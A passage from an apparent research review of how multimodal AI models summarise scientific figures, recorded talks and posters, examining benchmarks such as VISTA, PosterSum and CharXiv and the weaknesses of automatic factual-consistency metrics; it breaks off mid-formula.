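Almost all of the roughly 75% comes from the paragraph, since the text in the figure adds only 1.5 percentage points. The percentage for random paragraphs shows that much of the overlap is the paper's general vocabulary. A matched word also does not mean the paragraph supports the caption's claim, since "accuracy" could appear in both even if they disagreed about which method was more accurate.

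Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned PEGASUS, a text summarisation model, to write captions from the paragraph and the text in the figure, without the image. Its captions scored 0.212 for two-word sequences shared with the original captions, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the better of two image-based models scored 0.073. In a separate comparison, experts preferred captions from a version of PEGASUS trained on longer captions over the original captions 47% of the time.

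Both image-based models were weak by current standards, so their scores do not show that images are useless. In *SciCap+*, Yang, Dabre and colleagues (2023) tested the image's contribution more directly by removing it from a model that had used it. They scored captions by their overlap with the authors' captions, giving extra weight to rare words. The model scored 55.8 with the paragraph, the text in the figure and the image, 56.4 without the image, and 4.6 with the image alone. The image encoder had not been trained on figures, and Yang and colleagues think its output was mostly noise.

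A newer model with a better encoder may use the figure, but a good caption does not prove that it did. In the annual SciCap Challenge, professional editors preferred GPT-4V's captions to the authors' own, but every team was given the paragraphs. Huang, Rossi and colleagues acknowledge in *Five Years of SCICAP* (2025) that many captioning projects, including their own, did not fully evaluate whether captions were faithful to the images. A better test is to remove the figure, as Yang and colleagues did, or replace it with a different one. If the caption stays the same, the model did not need the figure to write it.

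A model that relies on the paper's text also copies the text's errors into the caption. Suppose the authors update a chart and it now shows Method A overtaking Method B in round seven, but the paragraph about it still says round five. A model that paraphrases the paragraph will write "round five", and the caption will contradict the figure.

Overstatement can pass into a summary in the same way. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covered one model and a few journals from one publisher. If the pattern is general, a model given only the abstract may overstate a result even if it repeats the abstract's wording exactly.

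In the original SciCap collection, the researchers found no mention of 18.8% of the figures in the papers' text. A model captioning one of these figures has to rely on the image and whatever it can infer from the rest of the paper, so good results on figures that the text discusses are weak evidence of how well it will do.

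## Tests on recorded talks and conference posters

A recorded talk or a poster combines charts, tables, technical terms and prose, so a summary of either can contain any of the errors described so far. The two main tests are VISTA, for talks, and PosterSum, for posters. In both, the model writes a summary and the researchers compare it with the paper's abstract.

### Consistency scores on VISTA

The 18,599 talks in VISTA come from NeurIPS, ICML and the main computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024. *What Is That Talk About?* excludes tutorials, invited talks and videos shorter than one minute or longer than 30 from the dataset. It uses 80% of the talks to train models and 1,859 to test them.

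The researchers tested the open models in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, a model received the talk and a one-line request for a summary. In full fine-tuning, the researchers adjusted all of the model's parameters using the training talks and their abstracts. The third setting was QLoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and trains a small number of added parameters while leaving the original ones fixed. The researchers tested the three commercial models only in the zero-shot setting.

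The researchers set the open video models to use 32 frames per video, which is one frame every 13 seconds if the frames are spread evenly over a talk of average length. An average talk has about 16 shots, so the frames would probably include most slides but miss the briefest ones.

The table gives scores on FactVC, an automatic measure of how well a text matches a video. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages of correct statements.

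| Model | Input | Zero-shot | QLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Video | 52.02 | – | – |
| GPT-o1 | Video | 51.36 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Video | 50.11 | – | – |
| mPLUG-Owl3 with planning | Video | 47.37 | 73.11 | 75.41 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Video | 42.07 | 70.08 | 71.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | Video | 40.12 | 66.14 | 73.42 |
| Video-LLaVA | Video | 36.45 | 59.13 | 66.12 |
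| LLaMA-VID | Video | 36.39 | 62.20 | 68.30 |
| Video-ChatGPT | Video | 33.21 | 55.02 | 66.09 |
| Video-LLaMA | Video | 32.25 | 52.05 | 64.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | Transcript | 34.32 | 53.22 | 63.38 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio | 34.31 | 54.27 | 66.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | On-screen text | 34.06 | 53.19 | 65.84 |

The authors' own abstracts scored 88.54. Among the fully fine-tuned models without planning, mPLUG-Owl3 did best on most of the paper's measures, but LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave beat it on this one.

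Fine-tuning raised every open model's score by about 30 points, including Llama 3.1's. Better vision cannot explain Llama's gain, because the model worked from the same transcripts before and after fine-tuning. It may have learned to choose better facts from the transcripts, but it also learned to write like an abstract, and FactVC may give that style higher scores.

The fully fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl3 still scored 51.02 when it received only the first 10% of each video, about 40 seconds of an average talk. GPT-o1 scored almost the same with the whole talk, even though the opening seconds of a talk seldom contain its results. Assuming the researchers scored both sets of summaries against the full videos, the 20-point gap between GPT-o1 and the fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl3 is weak evidence of how many false statements each model made.

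### Whether the models used the figures

The VISTA researchers cite the best video models' lead as evidence that video is important for the task. After full fine-tuning, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and mPLUG-Owl3 scored 5 to 7 points higher than Qwen2-Audio, which received only the talk's audio. But Qwen2-Audio beat three of the six ordinary video models, and Llama with on-screen text beat one.

This is weak evidence that any model read a chart. The systems contain different language models, so the best two may have scored higher only because theirs write better. Most of the video models could not process sound, so the comparison is mostly between slides alone and speech alone. FactVC also compares the summary with the video, which may favour models given video as input.

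Slides also contain titles and bullet points, and a model can learn a lot from these without looking at a figure. Llama received the on-screen words only as OCR text, without their layout. When given only part of the video, the fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl3 scored higher on the last 30% (57.36) than on the first 30% (54.10), probably because speakers restate their findings at the end, often in words.

A model can match many abstracts without reading any figures. For example, the abstract of the talk on kernel tests contains no numbers. The VISTA researchers did not test the models with the charts and tables blanked out, or give any model the video and the transcript together.

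### Planning a summary with questions

The planning version of mPLUG-Owl3, which writes questions before its summary, draws on a linguistic theory in which each sentence of a text answers an implicit question. The researchers built it in three steps and then applied it to new talks:

1. For every sentence in a training abstract, GPT-o1 received that sentence and the ones before it, and wrote a question that the sentence answers. The questions, in order, are the plan.
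2. The researchers trained one copy of mPLUG-Owl3 to write the plan from the video.
3. They trained a second copy to write the abstract from the video and the plan.
4. For a new talk, the first copy writes the questions and the second writes a summary that answers them in order.

An ordinary model learns *P*(*s* | *v*), the probability of a summary *s* given the video *v*, while the second copy learns *P*(*s* | *v*, *p*), where *p* is the plan. For the talk on kernel tests, the plan had three questions: how such tests usually tune their settings, what the new idea is, and what advantages it has over splitting the data.

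With full fine-tuning, planning raised FactVC from 71.94 to 75.41 but hardly changed the overlap with the abstracts. Planning scored 47.37 in the "zero-shot" setting, which was not fully zero-shot because the researchers had trained the copy of the model that writes the questions.

They also varied how GPT-o1 wrote the training plans:

| Plan | FactVC |
|---|---|
| One question per sentence, written in order | 75.41 |
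| All questions written at once from the whole abstract | 73.32 |
| No plan | 71.94 |
| Questions for the first three sentences only | 71.26 |
| Questions for three random sentences | 64.28 |
| Questions for the last three sentences | 63.82 |

An incomplete plan was worse than none, presumably because the summary then covers only part of the talk. Irrelevant questions also lowered the scores. A few had little effect, but scores were lowest when the researchers replaced the whole plan with them. Questions from Llama 3.1 or from a specialised question-writing system were less useful than those from GPT-o1.

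Planning also gives some control over length. When the researchers deleted 60% of the questions, the average summary shrank from 202 tokens to 100. When told to shorten its own summaries by 60%, GPT-o1 only cut them from 267 tokens to 185.

No step checks the answers against the talk. If the first copy generates a question about how much faster a method is and the speaker never mentioned speed, the second copy may well answer with a made-up number. Many models made this kind of mistake when asked about things a chart did not show.

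### Human ratings of 50 talks

For 50 of the test talks, three graduate students per talk watched the video and rated five summaries: the authors' abstract and one each from GPT-o1, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, and mPLUG-Owl3 with and without planning. The students rated the abstracts significantly higher than every model's summaries on every quality, including faithfulness. Among the models, mPLUG-Owl3 with planning scored significantly higher than the others on faithfulness, coherence and informativeness. The paper describes the abstracts as "81.7% more likely" to be rated best, which probably means they came first in 81.7% of the rankings.

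GPT-o1 came last 63.2% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 17.8%. GPT-o1 was one of the strongest models of its time, but it was the only one in the comparison tested zero-shot. The others had been trained on almost 15,000 abstracts from the same conferences, while GPT-o1 was not prompted to make its summary resemble an abstract. The raters may have penalised its format and level of detail as well as its errors.

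A second collection of talks suggests that fine-tuning does not always give such an advantage. *NUTSHELL* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 6,316 talks from computational linguistics conferences and compared systems that work from speech alone. One was a fine-tuned speech model. Another used Whisper to transcribe the talk and Llama 3.1 to summarise the transcript, both without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's summaries shared slightly more wording with the abstracts, but experts who ranked three systems on 30 talks put the Whisper and Llama system marginally ahead, with an average rank of 1.53 compared with 1.60. The experts compared the summaries with the abstracts, not the talks, so their rankings do not directly measure consistency with the source.

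### Newer models on the same talks

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested five models from 2026 on VISTA's 1,859 test talks. The models received the video, the transcript and a detailed prompt asking for an abstract. Four automatic methods then split each summary into single claims and checked each claim against the transcript. The scores, averaged across the four methods, are roughly the share of claims that the transcript supported.

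| Summary by | Score against the transcript |
|---|---|
| The paper's authors | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.731 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.726 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.721 |

About a quarter of the models' claims therefore had no support in the transcript. The slides did not count as evidence, so this share is not a hallucination rate.

People also rated summaries of 300 of the talks. On a subset of 24, the abstracts scored 0.29 points higher than the average model for faithfulness on a five-point scale, and 0.12 points lower for coherence. The abstracts are public and may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers had people write new summaries of those 24 talks. The gap in faithfulness grew slightly, to 0.32 points. The raters had passed a qualification test, but most were probably not specialists in the subject.

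The 2026 models were still less faithful than the human writers, but the difference was modest. The two studies used different measures and raters, so the improvement over GPT-o1 cannot be calculated.

Older models also remain in use on VISTA. Chu and Lao (2026), in *HAS*, tried to improve six open video models from the original study by directing their attention to important moments. A separate program gives each frame *t* an importance score *h*ₜ between 0 and 1. In selected parts of the model, the method multiplies the frame's attention weight by

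(*h*ₜ + ε)ᶜ,

where *c* sets the strength of the effect and the small constant ε keeps unimportant frames from disappearing completely. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

The average FactVC score with this method was 50.11, compared with 42.07 for the best of the six models without it. Chu and Lao used reference summaries to set its strength, so the comparison with zero-shot models is not quite fair. They also took their scores for GPT-o1 and Gemini 2.0 from the original study, so the "leading" models that their result came close to are those of early 2025.

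### Posters

*POSTERSUM* (Saxena, Minervini and Keller, 2025) pairs 16,305 poster images from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS with the papers' abstracts. The posters date from 2022 to 2024 and average 3,547 by 2,454 pixels. For the commercial models, the researchers shrank them to at most 2,048 pixels wide. This leaves about a third of the pixels in an average poster, and axis labels and table entries would lose the most legibility.

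The main measure is ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording between a summary and the abstract.

| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Segment & Summarize | 24.18 |
| GPT-4o | 22.30 |
| MiniCPM, prompted to work step by step | 21.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 20.89 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, fine-tuned | 20.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.51 |
| OCR text (MMOCR), summarised by Llama 3.1 | 15.49 |
| OCR text (MMOCR), unedited | 12.73 |
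| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.08 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11.01 |
| OCR text (Pytesseract), unedited | 9.26 |

Llama 3.1, given only OCR text, beat both Qwen2-VL and the untrained Llama 3.2 Vision, which received the image. Saxena and colleagues conclude that some multimodal models still had trouble extracting text.

Their own method, Segment & Summarize, needs no training. An image segmentation program divides the poster into regions, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into eight groups. MiniCPM then describes the text, tables, figures and equations in each group, and Llama 3.1 combines the eight descriptions into an abstract.

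The score fell from 24.18 to 22.76 when the researchers skipped the clustering and used the eight largest regions. When a different model, mPLUG-DocOwl2, wrote the descriptions, the method scored 20.61, compared with 19.71 when that model worked from the whole poster. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the model that reads the regions. Llama never receives the poster, so it cannot correct MiniCPM's misreadings.

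None of these scores measures factual consistency. In one example from the paper, a poster presents a method with two parts, "Category-aware Data Mixing" (CDM) and "Adaptive Semantic Topology Refinement" (ASTR). GPT-4o's summary wrongly called them "Contrastive Data Mixing" and "Anchored Semantic Topology Reasoning". The wrong names have the right initials and share at least half of their words with the correct ones, so they barely lower GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score.

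The preprint included two automatic consistency measures, SummaC and FActScore. Saxena and colleagues used them to compare the summaries with the abstracts, because the measures cannot read a poster. GPT-4o scored 23 out of 100 on one and 94 on the other. The researchers decided that both work badly on scientific text, and the published version has human ratings instead.

Forty people with master's degrees or doctorates rated four systems on 40 posters. Segment & Summarize averaged 3.70 out of 5 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 3.13, MiniCPM 3.12 and the fine-tuned Llama 2.98. These ratings are the only direct evidence on factual consistency in PosterSum, and they are limited because the raters were not required to know anything about machine learning and had the abstract beside the poster. A rater could easily have accepted a statement because it was in the abstract, without finding it on the poster.

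### Whether an abstract is a fair summary of a talk or poster

The VISTA researchers checked this assumption by having two doctoral students judge whether the abstracts of 500 talks were concise and accurate summaries of the videos. The students rejected none of the abstracts.

Züfle and colleagues asked more specific questions and got a different answer. Experts examined 30 pairs of talks and abstracts and found that 63.3% of the abstracts contained information the speaker had not said. They also judged that 70% of the abstracts covered all the important content of the talk. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.466.

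Most of the missing information was web links and the names of datasets, models and competitions. Speakers seldom read these aloud but usually show them on a slide, so many of the abstracts might have passed if the slides had counted. Counting the slides might also have raised the abstracts' score of 0.798 in the 2026 study, which implies that about a fifth of their claims had no support in the transcript. Neither study measured how much would remain unsupported if the slides were included.

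The evidence for posters is only indirect. On average, 55% of the distinct words in an abstract, and 81% of its two-word sequences, do not appear in the text that OCR extracts from the poster. Paraphrasing and OCR errors account for some of this, so these figures do not show that half the facts are missing from the poster. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that a poster may differ from its paper.

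These mismatches can penalise correct statements. In the example above, both GPT-4o and Segment & Summarize mentioned results on medical data. The abstract does not, but two systems are unlikely to have invented the same detail, so it was probably on the poster. MiniCPM's summary named four test datasets, but the abstract names none, so comparing the two cannot show whether MiniCPM got them right.

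Züfle and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are still fair, because missing information puts every model at the same disadvantage. That is reasonable for models not trained on abstracts, but a fine-tuned model can learn what abstracts usually contain and gain points by guessing. Ji and colleagues' warning about training on references with unsupported content applies here. The fine-tuned Llama ended one poster summary with a link to the project's code, although that paper's abstract has no link. The link may have come from the poster, but the account name in it misspells the first author's name, Natalie, as "natale".

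A fairer reference would be a summary written from the talk or poster alone. The new summaries in the 2026 study come closest, but there were only 24 for VISTA, and the writers were allowed to consult academic papers.

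## Whether scientific content itself lowers performance

The VISTA researchers built their collection of talks partly because they believed that models do worse on scientific material. Their paper, *What Is That Talk About?*, reports that many recent studies have found weaker performance in scientific contexts, particularly on technical terminology, figures and tables, and suggests that a shortage of specialised training data may be largely responsible. Misread charts and garbled terms make this plausible, but they do not show that the same models would do better on a chart of football results or an equally rare word from everyday speech.

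The VISTA paper cites eight works for the statement. Three are surveys of other people's results. Bai and colleagues' survey of hallucination draws heavily on tests with everyday photographs, Liang and colleagues cover multimodal models in general, and Huang and colleagues cover chart understanding.

The other five works introduce datasets, models or tests. Multimodal ArXiv collects figures and captions from papers. Training on it improved an open model's mathematical reasoning about images, which fits the idea that models lacked such data. mPLUG-PaperOwl is a model trained to describe and analyse figures and tables from papers. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with geometry diagrams, charts, photographs and other images. RefineSumm pairs Wikipedia text and images with summaries, so it covers summarising but not science.

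MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, comes closest to comparing subjects. The models in its original tests did better in the humanities than in science and engineering. But an engineering question may require a calculation while an art question requires only recognising a style, so the questions differ in more than subject. None of the five works changes the terminology while keeping the rest of the task the same.

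### Three claims in one

The VISTA researchers' sentence combines three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What a test should change | What it should hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific material is harder than ordinary material | The subject | The task, size, layout, style of reference answer and scoring |
| Figures and tables are harder than text | The form of the information | The facts and the question |
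| Technical words are harder than common ones | The word | Its meaning, the sentence and the image |

Researchers could test whether technical terms cause errors by taking a chart of causes of death, changing "myocardial infarction" to "heart attack" in both the chart and the question, and leaving everything else alone. They would also need to test some rare everyday words, because technical terms tend to be rare, and rarity alone could cause errors. Speech recognisers get technical terms wrong far more often than other words, but the main studies of this selected the terms by their rarity, so they cannot show whether the errors come from rarity or technical meaning.

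To test whether the form of the information affects performance, researchers could present the same results as a chart, a table and a paragraph. Ho and colleagues compared tables with charts, but they did not include a paragraph version and also varied the type of input.

### Scientific and non-scientific tables

The closest thing to a controlled test of subject matter is *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (July 2025). Borisova, Barth and colleagues tested nine models zero-shot on 3,017 tables from scientific papers, Wikipedia and company earnings reports. Four open models (LLaVA-NeXT, Idefics3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL) received the tables as images, another four (Llama 3.2, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Qwen2.5) received them as text, and Gemini 2.0 Flash received both. The text versions were in HTML, XML, LaTeX and Python dictionary formats.

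The tables came from six existing collections. The scores below are averages across models and formats. METEOR and ROUGE-L both measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. METEOR also counts some synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

| Collection | Source of tables | Task | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComTQA, scientific part | Biomedical papers | Answer a question | 0.14 | 0.09 |
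| numericNLG | Computational linguistics papers | Describe the table | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| SciGen | Mostly computer science papers | Describe the table | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ComTQA, financial part | Earnings reports | Answer a question | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Logic2Text | Wikipedia | Turn a logical formula into a sentence | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| LogicNLG | Wikipedia | Fill the gaps in a sentence | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The average ROUGE-L score was 0.15 for the scientific collections and 0.36 for the others, and the average METEOR scores were 0.15 and 0.33. Borisova and colleagues conclude that models have significant trouble with scientific tables and report a difference of "up to 34%". That figure appears to be the 0.34 gap on BLEURT, a trained similarity measure whose scores are not percentages.

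Most of the gap comes from differences between the collections' tasks. For SciGen and numericNLG, a model had to choose the main findings and write a description, which it could word in many ways. For LogicNLG, the prompt contained most of the answer. In one item, the model had to complete "the album ___ was first released in ___", and the reference answer was "the album Black Ice was first released in Europe".

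The effect on the score is easy to calculate. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, ignoring any words in between. If this sequence has *L* words, the model's answer has *m* and the reference has *n*,

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

A model that wrote "the album Thriller was first released in Japan" would get both gaps wrong but still match six words, scoring 12/17, or 0.71. That is well above the models' average of 0.52 on this collection. One of the biomedical questions has the reference answer "0.14%", and a model that gave this value correctly in a seven-word sentence would score 2/8, or 0.25.

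Logic2Text also gives the model much of the answer. In the paper's example, the logical formula already contains the name of the football player that the sentence should identify, so a model could write the sentence without reading the table.

The scientific and financial parts of ComTQA are the only pair with the same task in both domains, and their ROUGE-L scores differed by just 0.03. This gap contributes about 5% of the total difference between the scientific and non-scientific averages. The scientific part scored slightly higher on METEOR. The BLEURT result is unclear because the financial part is ahead by 0.17 in the paper's results table, but the scientific part is ahead in the paper's text.

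This near-tie is weak evidence that subject matter makes no difference. Both parts scored so low that a real difference could be hard to see, and the scores were low partly because the models replied in full sentences while the reference answers were short. Earnings reports are specialised documents too, with their own abbreviations and dense numbers. When the tables were images, the prompts included the table's caption and footnote for the biomedical questions but not for the financial ones.

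### Other explanations for the gap

Borisova and colleagues give the complexity of the data and tasks as one possible explanation, along with a shortage of scientific training data and a lack of knowledge of the field. They did not match the tables by size or layout, and a results table with nested headings could be harder than a short list of album releases even if both were about music.

Converting the tables may also have lowered the scientific scores. On SciGen, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.17 for images and for the dictionary format, but 0.11 for HTML, XML and LaTeX. The other scientific collection with the same task, numericNLG, shows no such drop. The researchers took the three low-scoring SciGen versions from the papers' source files and located each table by its caption, so some models may have received the wrong table or a damaged one. But the researchers checked about 100 examples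 of each format by hand, which makes a widespread fault less likely.

The ranking of models also depends on the metric. Idefics3, which gave the shortest answers at an average of 139 characters, beat Gemini on images by ROUGE-L, 0.42 to 0.33, but Gemini was ahead on METEOR, 0.27 to 0.23. *ChartDiff* (2026) found a similar conflict in summaries that compare pairs of charts. Specialised systems and multi-stage pipelines had higher ROUGE scores, but a GPT-based judge gave its best ratings to summaries by leading general models. A low ROUGE score on a scientific table may therefore mean only that the model worded a sound description differently from the paper.

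In the table study, using images instead of text did not obviously lower performance. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.32 for images and 0.23–0.24 for the text formats, but different open models handled the two kinds of input. Gemini, the only model tested on both, scored 0.33 with images and 0.31 with text.

Individual errors look alike in the two domains. In one example from each, Llama 3.2 gave the value from the cell next to the correct one. It gave a company's 2014 income when asked for the 2013 figure in a financial table. In a biomedical table, it gave the value for the wrong vaccine, 0.10 instead of 0.14.

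Another biomedical question asked which dataset had the most genes. Llama chose one with 918 instead of the correct one with 4,966. Borisova and colleagues point out that Llama's software splits "4966" into "496" and "6", so the model may have compared 918 with 496. This problem would affect numbers of a certain length in any subject. It cannot fully explain the error, because Mistral-Nemo, which splits numbers into single digits, also got the question wrong. The researchers picked these examples from a handful of cases, so they illustrate possible causes but do not show how common each one is.

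These models scored lower on the scientific collections, but the study does not show that scientific content caused the lower scores. It did not give every collection the same task, a control that Borisova and colleagues leave to future work.

### Current scores on scientific figures

The models in the table study had at most 14 billion parameters, apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose size is not public. Newer and larger models do far better on scientific charts. The most widely used test is CharXiv, which contains 2,323 charts from papers. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, 1,000 of them form a set that has five questions per chart. Four are descriptive questions about basic elements, and one is a reasoning question that requires the model to combine information from different parts of the chart.

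In 2024, the best model on the reasoning questions, GPT-4o, scored 47.1%, while people scored 80.5%. By mid-2026, several models had passed the human score. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.9% without software tools and 93.5% with them. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.5% without tools, the same as people, and 89.9% with them. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 91.0% and Kimi K2.6 at 86.7%. Small differences between lists mean little because tools can add more than nine points.

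Scores on all 5,000 questions are not comparable with the human figure, because four-fifths of those questions are descriptive. If *D* is a model's accuracy on descriptive questions and *R* its accuracy on reasoning questions, its overall accuracy is

(4*D* + *R*) / 5.

Mercor, a company that tests AI models, reports a top score of 95.3% on the 5,000 public questions. A model could reach that score by answering every descriptive question correctly and only 76.5% of the reasoning questions, which is below the human score.

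Mercor also extended the test with held-out material. All four models for which it gives both scores did worse on the extended version:

| Model | Original CharXiv | Extended CharXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

The leader on the extended version, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 86.4%. The original questions have been public since 2024, so one possible reason for the drop is that the models were trained on them or close copies. Another is that the new questions are harder. The scores fit either explanation, and the lower ones deserve more weight in predicting how a model will handle a new paper.

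A comparison with general charts suggests that scientific charts are no longer a special weakness of the best models. On ChartMuseum, which contains questions about real-world charts on many subjects, Claude Mythos 5 scored 85.9% without tools and 93.2% with them, almost the same as on CharXiv's reasoning questions. People answered 93% of the ChartMuseum questions correctly but scored 12.5 points lower on CharXiv. This comparison is rough because the questions and the human participants differed.

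Scores remain lower on Chartography, the test of professional charts whose designers deliberately kept difficult questions. The best score was 45% in July 2026, but Surge AI, which made the test, now lists 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Pictures of physical data

Many scientific images show how measured or simulated quantities vary from place to place, such as a map of sea temperatures or the flow of air around a car. *SVLAT* (Do, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of how well the general public reads such images, with 49 questions about 18 still images and animations. The researchers removed questions that depended on outside knowledge or unexplained terminology, so a person should be able to answer each one from the image and its caption.

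This rule makes the test useful for separating the three claims. If a model fails a question, the cause is probably difficulty reading the image rather than unfamiliar terms.

On average, 485 people answered 35.2 of 51 questions correctly, or 69%. The researchers later dropped two of the questions because they worked badly. About two-thirds of the people had a university degree, but the researchers did not recruit specialists. People found it hard to estimate quantities. On a terrain map, 84% could pick out the highest of several marked points, but only 39% could estimate how much higher one point was than another. For an animation of air pressure on a car's windscreen, 27% correctly estimated the difference between the highest and lowest values.

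*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Scientific Visualization Literacy* (Do, Ta and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial and three open models on scientific visualization literacy in July 2026. Gemini did best and beat the human average on every subset of questions evaluated, while all three open models fell below it. The models were good at reading scientific illustrations, finding features and judging positions. They were weaker at estimating quantities and at reading flow images that show direction with a dense texture or trace the paths of particles. Common errors included getting the direction of a flow wrong and misunderstanding what a colour or symbol stood for.

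People also found it hard to estimate quantities, so some of this weakness is not specific to models. Beating the public average is a modest standard for a model trusted to summarise a fluid dynamics paper, because the paper's intended readers would do much better than the average participant.

### From short questions to long summaries

Even a model that outperforms people on all these tests could write unreliable summaries, because a test question specifies what to look for. For example, "Which method is more accurate at round ten?" concerns one place on the chart and has two possible answers. To summarise the chart, a model has to identify which results matter and determine how far they apply. It may also add a cause that the chart does not show, an error that no question about the chart would have prompted.

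Multiple-choice tests are even less like summarising. In 2024, Roberts, Han and colleagues introduced SciFIBench, a set of 2,000 questions built from figures and captions in papers. They used an automatic filter to find wrong options that closely resembled the right one, which makes guessing harder. But a model that can recognise the right caption may be unable to write it, as the 2024 tests on figures from *Nature Communications* showed.

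Small error rates also add up over a long summary. If errors are independent, a model would need to get about 99.5% of statements right for nine out of ten 20-statement summaries to be error-free, and no CharXiv score is that high.

Question scores can also understate how accurately a model summarises. Test designers often choose details that are hard to read, while a model writing freely can leave them out or take its numbers from the surrounding text. GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on Mercor's extended questions, but 95.0% of its statements were correct when it described charts from papers for ChartFI. This 12-point gap shows that a question score cannot be converted directly into an error rate for summaries, but it does not measure the benefit of free choice, because the charts and the scoring also differed.

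## Automatic measures of factual consistency

Researchers also need to score summaries directly, because a model's high scores on chart questions do not show how often its summaries are wrong. Checking each statement against the source by hand takes too long for the thousands of summaries in a large test, so researchers have written programs that score them automatically. Some programs compare a summary with a reference summary, some with the images or text of the source, and some with a list of facts that people have prepared.

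An invented example shows how they differ. A line chart plots the accuracy of two methods over ten rounds of training, with Method A finishing at 82% and Method B at 79%. A model writes:

> Accuracy rises for both methods. Method A reaches 87% by round ten. Method B finishes lower, at 79%.

The summary's only error is the figure of 87%, which should be 82%. A good measure of factual consistency would score the summary well below a corrected version.

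### Word overlap and word similarity

ROUGE dates from 2004 and is still a standard measure of summaries, although it usually ignores the source. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, is like ROUGE-L but counts the words shared with the reference summary in any order. With *M* shared words in a summary of *m* words and a reference of *n*,

ROUGE-1 = 2*M* / (*m* + *n*).

Suppose the reference is "Both methods improve over ten rounds. Method A reaches 82% accuracy. Method B reaches 79%." It has 15 words, counting each number as a word, and the model's summary has 18. The model wrote 87% instead of 82%, so 10 words match ("method" counts twice because it appears twice in both texts) and the score is 20/33, or 0.61. With 82%, 11 words would match and the score would be 22/33, or 0.67.

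Changes in wording have a much larger effect than the wrong number:

| Text | Correct? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's summary with 82% | Yes | 0.67 |
| The model's summary with 87% | No | 0.61 |
| The reference with 87% in place of 82% | No | 0.93 |
| The reference with 82% and 79% swapped | No | 1.00 |

The last text swaps the two methods' results but still gets a perfect score, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, would penalise the swap, but it would also penalise a correct summary that is worded differently. A single wrong number affects the score less in a longer text. If the summary and the reference each have 200 words, one wrong number lowers ROUGE-1 by only 0.005.

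BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. The language model BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program then finds the closest match for each word in the other text and averages the similarities. It can therefore match "rises" with "improve", an advantage over ROUGE. But if one text has 87 where the other has 82, the two numbers may also count as a close match because they appear in almost the same context.

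BERTScore also varies little between systems. In the VISTA results in *What Is That Talk About?*, it ranges only from 80.3 to 84.4 across all models and training types, while FactVC ranges from 32 to 75.

Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, compared automatic measures with human ratings of factual accuracy for 1,000 machine-written video captions. The correlation was 0.17 for ROUGE-L and 0.24 for BERTScore, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

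They also used 1,900 pairs of captions, each pairing a correct caption with a copy that had at least one visual detail changed. ROUGE-L scored the correct caption higher in 57% of pairs, little better than guessing, while BERTScore did so in 87%. BERTScore can therefore often detect a changed detail when the rest of the text stays the same. Summaries by different models also differ in wording and choice of content, which probably hides most of the effect that a wrong detail has on the score.

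Some researchers still use these measures to study hallucination. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six models summarise eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology with seven different prompts. They used ROUGE, BERTScore and similar measures to compare each of the 336 summaries with the abstract itself, and treated closer agreement as a sign of less hallucination.

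Prompts that repeated one or two important sentences from the abstract significantly increased word overlap, but so did prompts that repeated random sentences. A simple explanation is that the models copied more of the abstract's words. Copying may reduce hallucination, but none of the measures checks whether a summary's statements agree with the abstract. A summary that copied most of the abstract but reversed its conclusion would score very well.

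### Similarity between text and video

FactVC, which Liu and Wan introduced in the same paper, can compare a text directly with a video, without a reference summary. It is built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a picture and a text that belong together should have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are.

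FactVC has two parts:

1. The coarse part averages the vectors of all the sampled frames and compares the result with the vector of the whole text. It measures whether the text suits the video in general.
2. The fine part compares every word with every frame, keeps the best match for each word, and averages these matches.

If *v*₁, *v*₂, … are the vectors of the frames, *v̄* is their average, *t* is the vector of the text and *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ are the vectors of its words,

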